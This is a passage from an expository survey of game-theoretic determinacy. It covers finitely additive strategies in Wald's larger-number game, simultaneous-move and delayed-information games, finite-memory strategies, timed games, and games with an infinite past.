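- Fix player 1's number. Player 2 names a larger one with probability 1, so she wins with probability 0. This holds for each of her numbers, so her average chance is 0.
- Fix player 2's number. Player 1 names a larger one with probability 1. This holds for each of his numbers, so her average chance is 1.

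With countably additive strategies, the two calculations always agree for bounded payoffs on whole numbers.

Maitra and Sudderth (1998), in *Finitely additive stochastic games with Borel measurable payoffs*, proved that a game has a value for every bounded Borel payoff, even with arbitrary sets of states and moves, if probabilities need only be finitely additive. Martin's proof with the game of claims carries over with minor changes. Flesch and colleagues point out that this approach fixes one order of calculation in advance. The value of the larger-number game depends on that order. If we fix player 1's number first, player 2 can hold her to 0 with a diffuse strategy, so the value is 0. If we fix player 2's number first, player 1 can guarantee 1 with a diffuse strategy, so the value is 1.

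Flesch and colleagues proved that the same happens in every one-round game with countably many moves and bounded payoffs. The value is the ordinary lower value under one order and the ordinary upper value under the other. Finite additivity therefore doesn't close the gap between them, and fixing the order gives one player the advantage at the outset.

Others have looked for a fairer rule. Schervish and Seidenfeld, in *A Fair Minimax Theorem for Two-Person (Zero-Sum) Games Involving Finitely Additive Strategies*, take weighted averages of the two orders. Capraro (2011), in *Solution of Wald's game using loadings and allowed strategies*, allows only strategies for which the order makes no difference. If a win pays 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, Capraro's rule gives the game the value 0.

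Khan and colleagues instead allow every joint probability that is consistent with the two strategies. They prove that every game with bounded payoffs then has an equilibrium, in which no player gains by switching to a single move. In Wald's game any two diffuse strategies form an equilibrium, because any fixed number loses to a diffuse strategy. But player 1's payoff in these equilibria can be any number from −1 to 1. So, unlike with ordinary probabilities, an equilibrium doesn't imply that the game has a value.

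Khan and colleagues narrow the possible payoffs by keeping only the equilibria that are limits of equilibria in finite versions of the game. The remaining payoffs are −1 if player 2 can name larger numbers than player 1 in the finite versions, 0 if both can name equally large numbers, and 1 if player 1 can name larger ones.

### Simultaneous moves without randomness

Matching pennies has no value if the players can't randomize, but many other games with simultaneous choices still have one. In *From Local to Global Determinacy in Concurrent Graph Games*, Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2021) describe each round as a table in which player 1 chooses a row, player 2 chooses a column, and the entry is the next state. They call a table *determined* if, whichever next states count as wins for player 1, either player 1 has a row that always wins or player 2 has a column that always wins.

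Matching pennies fails this test, but the following table with three next states passes it.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | *x* | *x* | *z* |
| Row 2 | *x* | *y* | *y* |
| Row 3 | *z* | *y* | *z* |

If two of the three states are winning for player 1, she can force a win by choosing a row that contains only those two. If only one is winning for her, player 2 can force a win by choosing a column without it. This is no longer always true if we swap the *y* in the centre with the *z* in the bottom right corner. Each row and each column then contains exactly one *z*, so if player 1 wins only with *z*, neither player can force a win.

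Bordais and colleagues proved that a game with a Borel objective and no chance is determined if all its tables are determined. They compare the game with a turn-based version, in which player 2 sees player 1's row before naming his column. By Martin's theorem, one player has a winning strategy in the turn-based version.

If player 1 has a winning strategy in the turn-based version, she can also use it when the players move simultaneously, because it never relied on seeing player 2's column in the current round. If player 2 has the winning strategy, he needs a column that works against all rows at once. For each row, his strategy has a reply that leads to some next state. Let *S* be the set of these states, and suppose that only the states in *S* count as wins for him. Every row contains a state in *S*, so player 1 has no row in which she always wins. Since the table is determined, he has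 a column whose entries all lie in *S*. He plays that column. Whichever state results, his winning strategy would have moved there in reply to some row, so he imagines that she chose that row and continues. The real play therefore passes through the same states as a play that he wins in the turn-based version.

The condition can't be weakened. For any table that isn't determined, and any Borel objective that neither player wins automatically, Bordais and colleagues construct a game without chance where this table is the only nontrivial interaction and neither player has a winning strategy. If all tables are determined, both players also have positional optimal strategies that don't randomize in games with chance on finite graphs with parity objectives.

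### Moves that the opponent sees late

When players move simultaneously, each learns the other's move a step late. *The determinacy of infinite games with eventual perfect monitoring* (Shmaya, 2009) allows much longer delays. The players take turns choosing from a finite set of moves, and before each turn they receive some information about the earlier moves. They never forget their own moves or what they have learned. Shmaya proved that the game has a value for every Borel objective if both players eventually learn every move, even if the delay depends on the history or the information arrives in pieces.

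An endurance contest shows why the players have to learn each other's moves eventually. On each turn a player stays or leaves, and moves after leaving have no effect. Player 1 wins if she leaves and player 2 either left before her or never leaves.

| Who eventually learns the opponent's moves | Lower value | Upper value |
|---|---|---|
| both players | 0 | 0 |
| only player 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| neither player | 0 | 1 |

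If player 2 learns her moves, he stays until he knows that she has left, and then he leaves. She loses whether she leaves or not, even if he learns of each move a thousand turns late.

If neither player learns anything, the contest is a larger-number game. A strategy of player 1 is a random choice of when to leave, if ever. For every ε > 0 there is a turn n such that she leaves after turn n with probability below ε. If player 2 leaves on turn n, player 1 wins with probability below ε. Likewise, against any strategy of player 2, she can leave so late that he is unlikely to leave after her.

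If only player 1 learns the opponent's moves, she can guarantee 1/2. She tosses a fair coin to decide whether to leave on her first turn, and from then on she copies player 2's last move. If he never leaves, she wins exactly when she left on her first turn. If he leaves at some point, she wins exactly when she did not leave on her first turn.

She can't guarantee winning with probability more than 1/2. Let *p* be the probability that she ever leaves if he always stays. If he always stays, she wins with probability *p*. If he leaves so late that she has almost certainly left by then if she ever would, she wins with probability at most about 1 − *p*. Either *p* or 1 − *p* is at most 1/2. But the upper value is 1, because he can't see her moves, so against any fixed strategy of his she can win with probability as close to 1 as she likes by leaving late enough.

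Shmaya's proof turns the game into one with public information. Since there are finitely many moves, Kőnig's lemma shows that for each turn there is a fixed later turn by which the opponent knows the move, however the game is played. In the new game, a player announces how she would randomize for everything she might know at that point. Chance makes the actual choice in public, but only at the later turn, when the opponent would have learned it. The new game has a value by a theorem of Martin. Shmaya then approximates the objective with closed sets to show that hearing the announced plans doesn't help the opponent.

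If the players have finitely many moves to choose from at each turn and don't forget what they learn, a game with a closed objective has a value even if they never see each other's moves. Exchanging the players gives the same result for open objectives. The objective in the endurance contest is neither open nor closed. To see that it isn't closed, suppose player 2 always stays and player 1 leaves later and later. Player 1 wins each of these plays, but they converge to the play in which nobody ever leaves, which she loses.

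Shmaya applies these results to tests of forecasters. An inspector compares a forecaster's daily predictions with what happens. Martin's theorem implies that a charlatan can pass any such test if the predictions concern only the next day, and the theorem on late information extends this to predictions about any finite number of days. Wojciech Olszewski and Alvaro Sandroni found a test that a charlatan can't pass, but it uses predictions about the whole infinite future. In the corresponding game, not every move eventually becomes known.

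### A game that requires counting

Strategies that a program can carry out are often limited to finite memory. Such a strategy keeps one of finitely many memory states, updates it after every move, and chooses its next move using only the current game state and the memory state. If both players are restricted to finite-memory strategies, a game may no longer be determined, even when they take turns and see everything.

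Player 2 owns a state where he can loop or move on to a state owned by player 1, where she can loop or leave. If he loops *n* times before moving on and she loops *m* times before leaving, she wins if *m* ≥ *n*. She also wins if he never moves on, but loses if he moves on and she never leaves.

With no restriction on her strategy, player 1 wins by counting player 2's loops and then looping equally often. With finite memory, she can't count arbitrarily many loops. The number *m* of times she loops depends only on her memory state when she enters her own state, so *m* can take only finitely many values. For example, a strategy with three memory states can count player 2's loops up to two and then count back down as she loops. She matches zero, one or two loops this way but loops only twice after any larger number, so player 2 beats this strategy by looping three times. In general, he wins by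 looping once more than the largest finite value of *m*, which he can do with finite memory.

Player 2 has no winning strategy with finite memory either. Without random choice, he loops a fixed number *n* of times, or forever. If *n* is finite, player 1 loops *n* times and leaves, which takes only finite memory because *n* is fixed. So among finite-memory strategies the lower value is 0 and the upper value is 1. Randomizing doesn't change this, because a random finite-memory strategy is unlikely to produce a very large finite number.

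The graph is finite, so the difficulty lies in the objective, which compares two numbers of unlimited size. This difficulty can't arise for *Muller* objectives, which combine Büchi conditions with "and", "or" and "not". Julius Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber proved for finite graphs that the winner of a Muller game always has a winning strategy with finite memory, and Yuri Gurevich and Leo Harrington extended this to arbitrary graphs. The winner may need some memory. For example, if player 1 must visit each of two rooms infinitely often from a central hall, she has to remember which room she visited last. In the usual proof, adding a record of the order in which states last appeared turns the Muller game into a parity game, where positional strategies are enough.

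Bojańczyk, Casares and colleagues (2026), in *Automata for MSO over Infinite Trees with Quantification over Borel Sets*, conjecture that finite memory is also enough for the winner of a *Muller–Borel game*, which combines Muller and Borel conditions. In such a game, the token moves left or right down an infinite binary tree and also carries one of finitely many labels. The winner depends on which labels recur infinitely often and on whether the token's branch belongs to given Borel sets. By Martin's theorem, one player has a winning strategy. Bojańczyk and colleagues also conjecture that an algorithm can compute a bound on the size of the winner's memory from the number of labels.

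The counting game doesn't refute the conjecture. If we represent each loop by a step to the left and every other move by a step to the right, the token's place in the tree records how often player 2 has looped. Player 1 can base her move on this place, so she needs no further memory. The tree doesn't record the earlier labels, so remembering them can be necessary.

The conjecture holds if there are only Büchi conditions, by the theorem on Muller games. It also holds if there is only one label, because then each position can be reached in only one way and every strategy is positional. This case is equivalent in strength to Martin's theorem.

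Less is known about *prioritized Borel games*, where priorities on the arrows replace the Büchi conditions. With two priorities, two memory states are enough for any number of labels. With three priorities, the necessary memory grows without limit as the number of labels increases. With one label and *k* priorities, *k* memory states are enough and sometimes necessary.

The conjecture by Bojańczyk and colleagues implies an earlier one by Saharon Shelah, that an algorithm can decide every statement about the infinite binary tree in a logic that quantifies over sets of nodes and Borel sets of branches. Bojańczyk and colleagues also mention a reason to doubt their conjecture. It implies that the logic can't distinguish the class of all Borel sets from the much smaller class of finite combinations of countable unions of closed sets, which is surprising for a logic that seems so expressive. However,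 a theorem that Manthe announced in 2024 implies the same for a related, weaker logic.

### Timed games that both players can win

The inequality between lower and upper value relies on every play having at most one winner. Early definitions of winning in timed games violated this condition. *The Element of Surprise in Timed Games* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2003) uses a model in which both players propose a move and a delay in every round, and the move with the shorter delay takes place. A player could avoid defeat by always proposing a delay of 0, so that time never passes. To rule this out, the definition of winning must account for which player is responsible if time stops.

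A player is *blameless* if their move comes first only finitely often. Under one earlier rule, a player wins if they are blameless, or if time goes on forever and they achieve their goal. When this rule applies to both players, both can win. Suppose that player 1 wants to reach a target, that any move of hers leads there, and that the rules force her to act within one time unit. She always proposes to act after exactly one unit, and player 2 always proposes to wait for two. She reaches the target and time goes on forever, so she wins. Player 2 never moves first, so he is blameless and also wins.

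de Alfaro and colleagues changed the rule so that blame matters only if time stops. If time goes on forever, the goal alone decides. If time stops, a player wins only by being blameless. No play now has two winners, but some have none, for instance when the players take turns proposing a delay of 0. The objectives are disjoint without being complementary. The alternative would be to declare one player the winner of such plays, and this player could then win a game in which time can't pass at all.

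Some timed games are undetermined even for reachability. In one example, player 1 must act first at some moment after time 1 to win, and there is no earliest such moment. Whatever delay above 1 player 2 proposes, she can propose one halfway between 1 and his, so he has no strategy that always stops her. But she has no winning strategy either, because she must propose her delay without knowing his. The game would still be undetermined if player 2's objective were the exact complement of hers, so unclaimed plays are not the only cause of indeterminacy.

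### Plays without a beginning

When a game has a starting state, applying the two players' strategies from that state produces a play. Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and Solan (2025), in *Games with infinite past*, study games with no starting state. The players see all earlier moves and choose from a finite set at the stages …, −2, −1, 0, so infinitely many moves precede every position and only finitely many follow it.

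In a game with no first stage, a strategy may allow no play. Suppose a single player chooses 0 or 1 at every stage, with the rule "choose 0 if all earlier moves were 1, and otherwise choose 1". A play of all 1s breaks the rule, because it requires a 0 after all 1s. If a play contains a 0, all earlier moves must have been 1s. But then the rule also required a 0 one stage earlier, which is a contradiction. The rule "repeat the last move" allows two plays, all 0s and all 1s. The payoff *f*(σ, τ) may therefore be undefined, and so may the formulas for the lower and upper value.

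Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues define an equilibrium as a pair of strategies together with one play that those strategies allow. At every position along the play, the strategies must form an equilibrium of the finite game that remains. In a win-or-lose game, backward induction identifies the player who can force a win from each position. An equilibrium exists exactly when there is a play whose winner could have forced a win from every position along it.

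If the players alternate and player 1's objective is closed, such a play exists. For each stage *n*, let *A*ₙ be the set of plays that she wins and in which every position from stage *n* on has label 1. These sets are closed and shrink as *n* goes back in time. If none is empty, Cantor's intersection theorem gives a play that belongs to all of them, because the space of plays is compact. If some *A*ₙ is empty, every position at stage *n* has label 2, and so does every earlier position. Player 2 can then win from stage *n* without making a mistake, and the resulting play has label 2 throughout.

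Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists whenever player 1's objective is on the first or second level of the Borel hierarchy. They also found a third-level objective for which the game has no equilibrium. Martin's theorem covers every Borel level when the future is infinite, so existence is guaranteed for far fewer objectives when the past is infinite. The difficulty largely disappears if we consider only plays that share the same distant past, meaning that any two of them agree up to some stage. The value can then be defined in the usual way.
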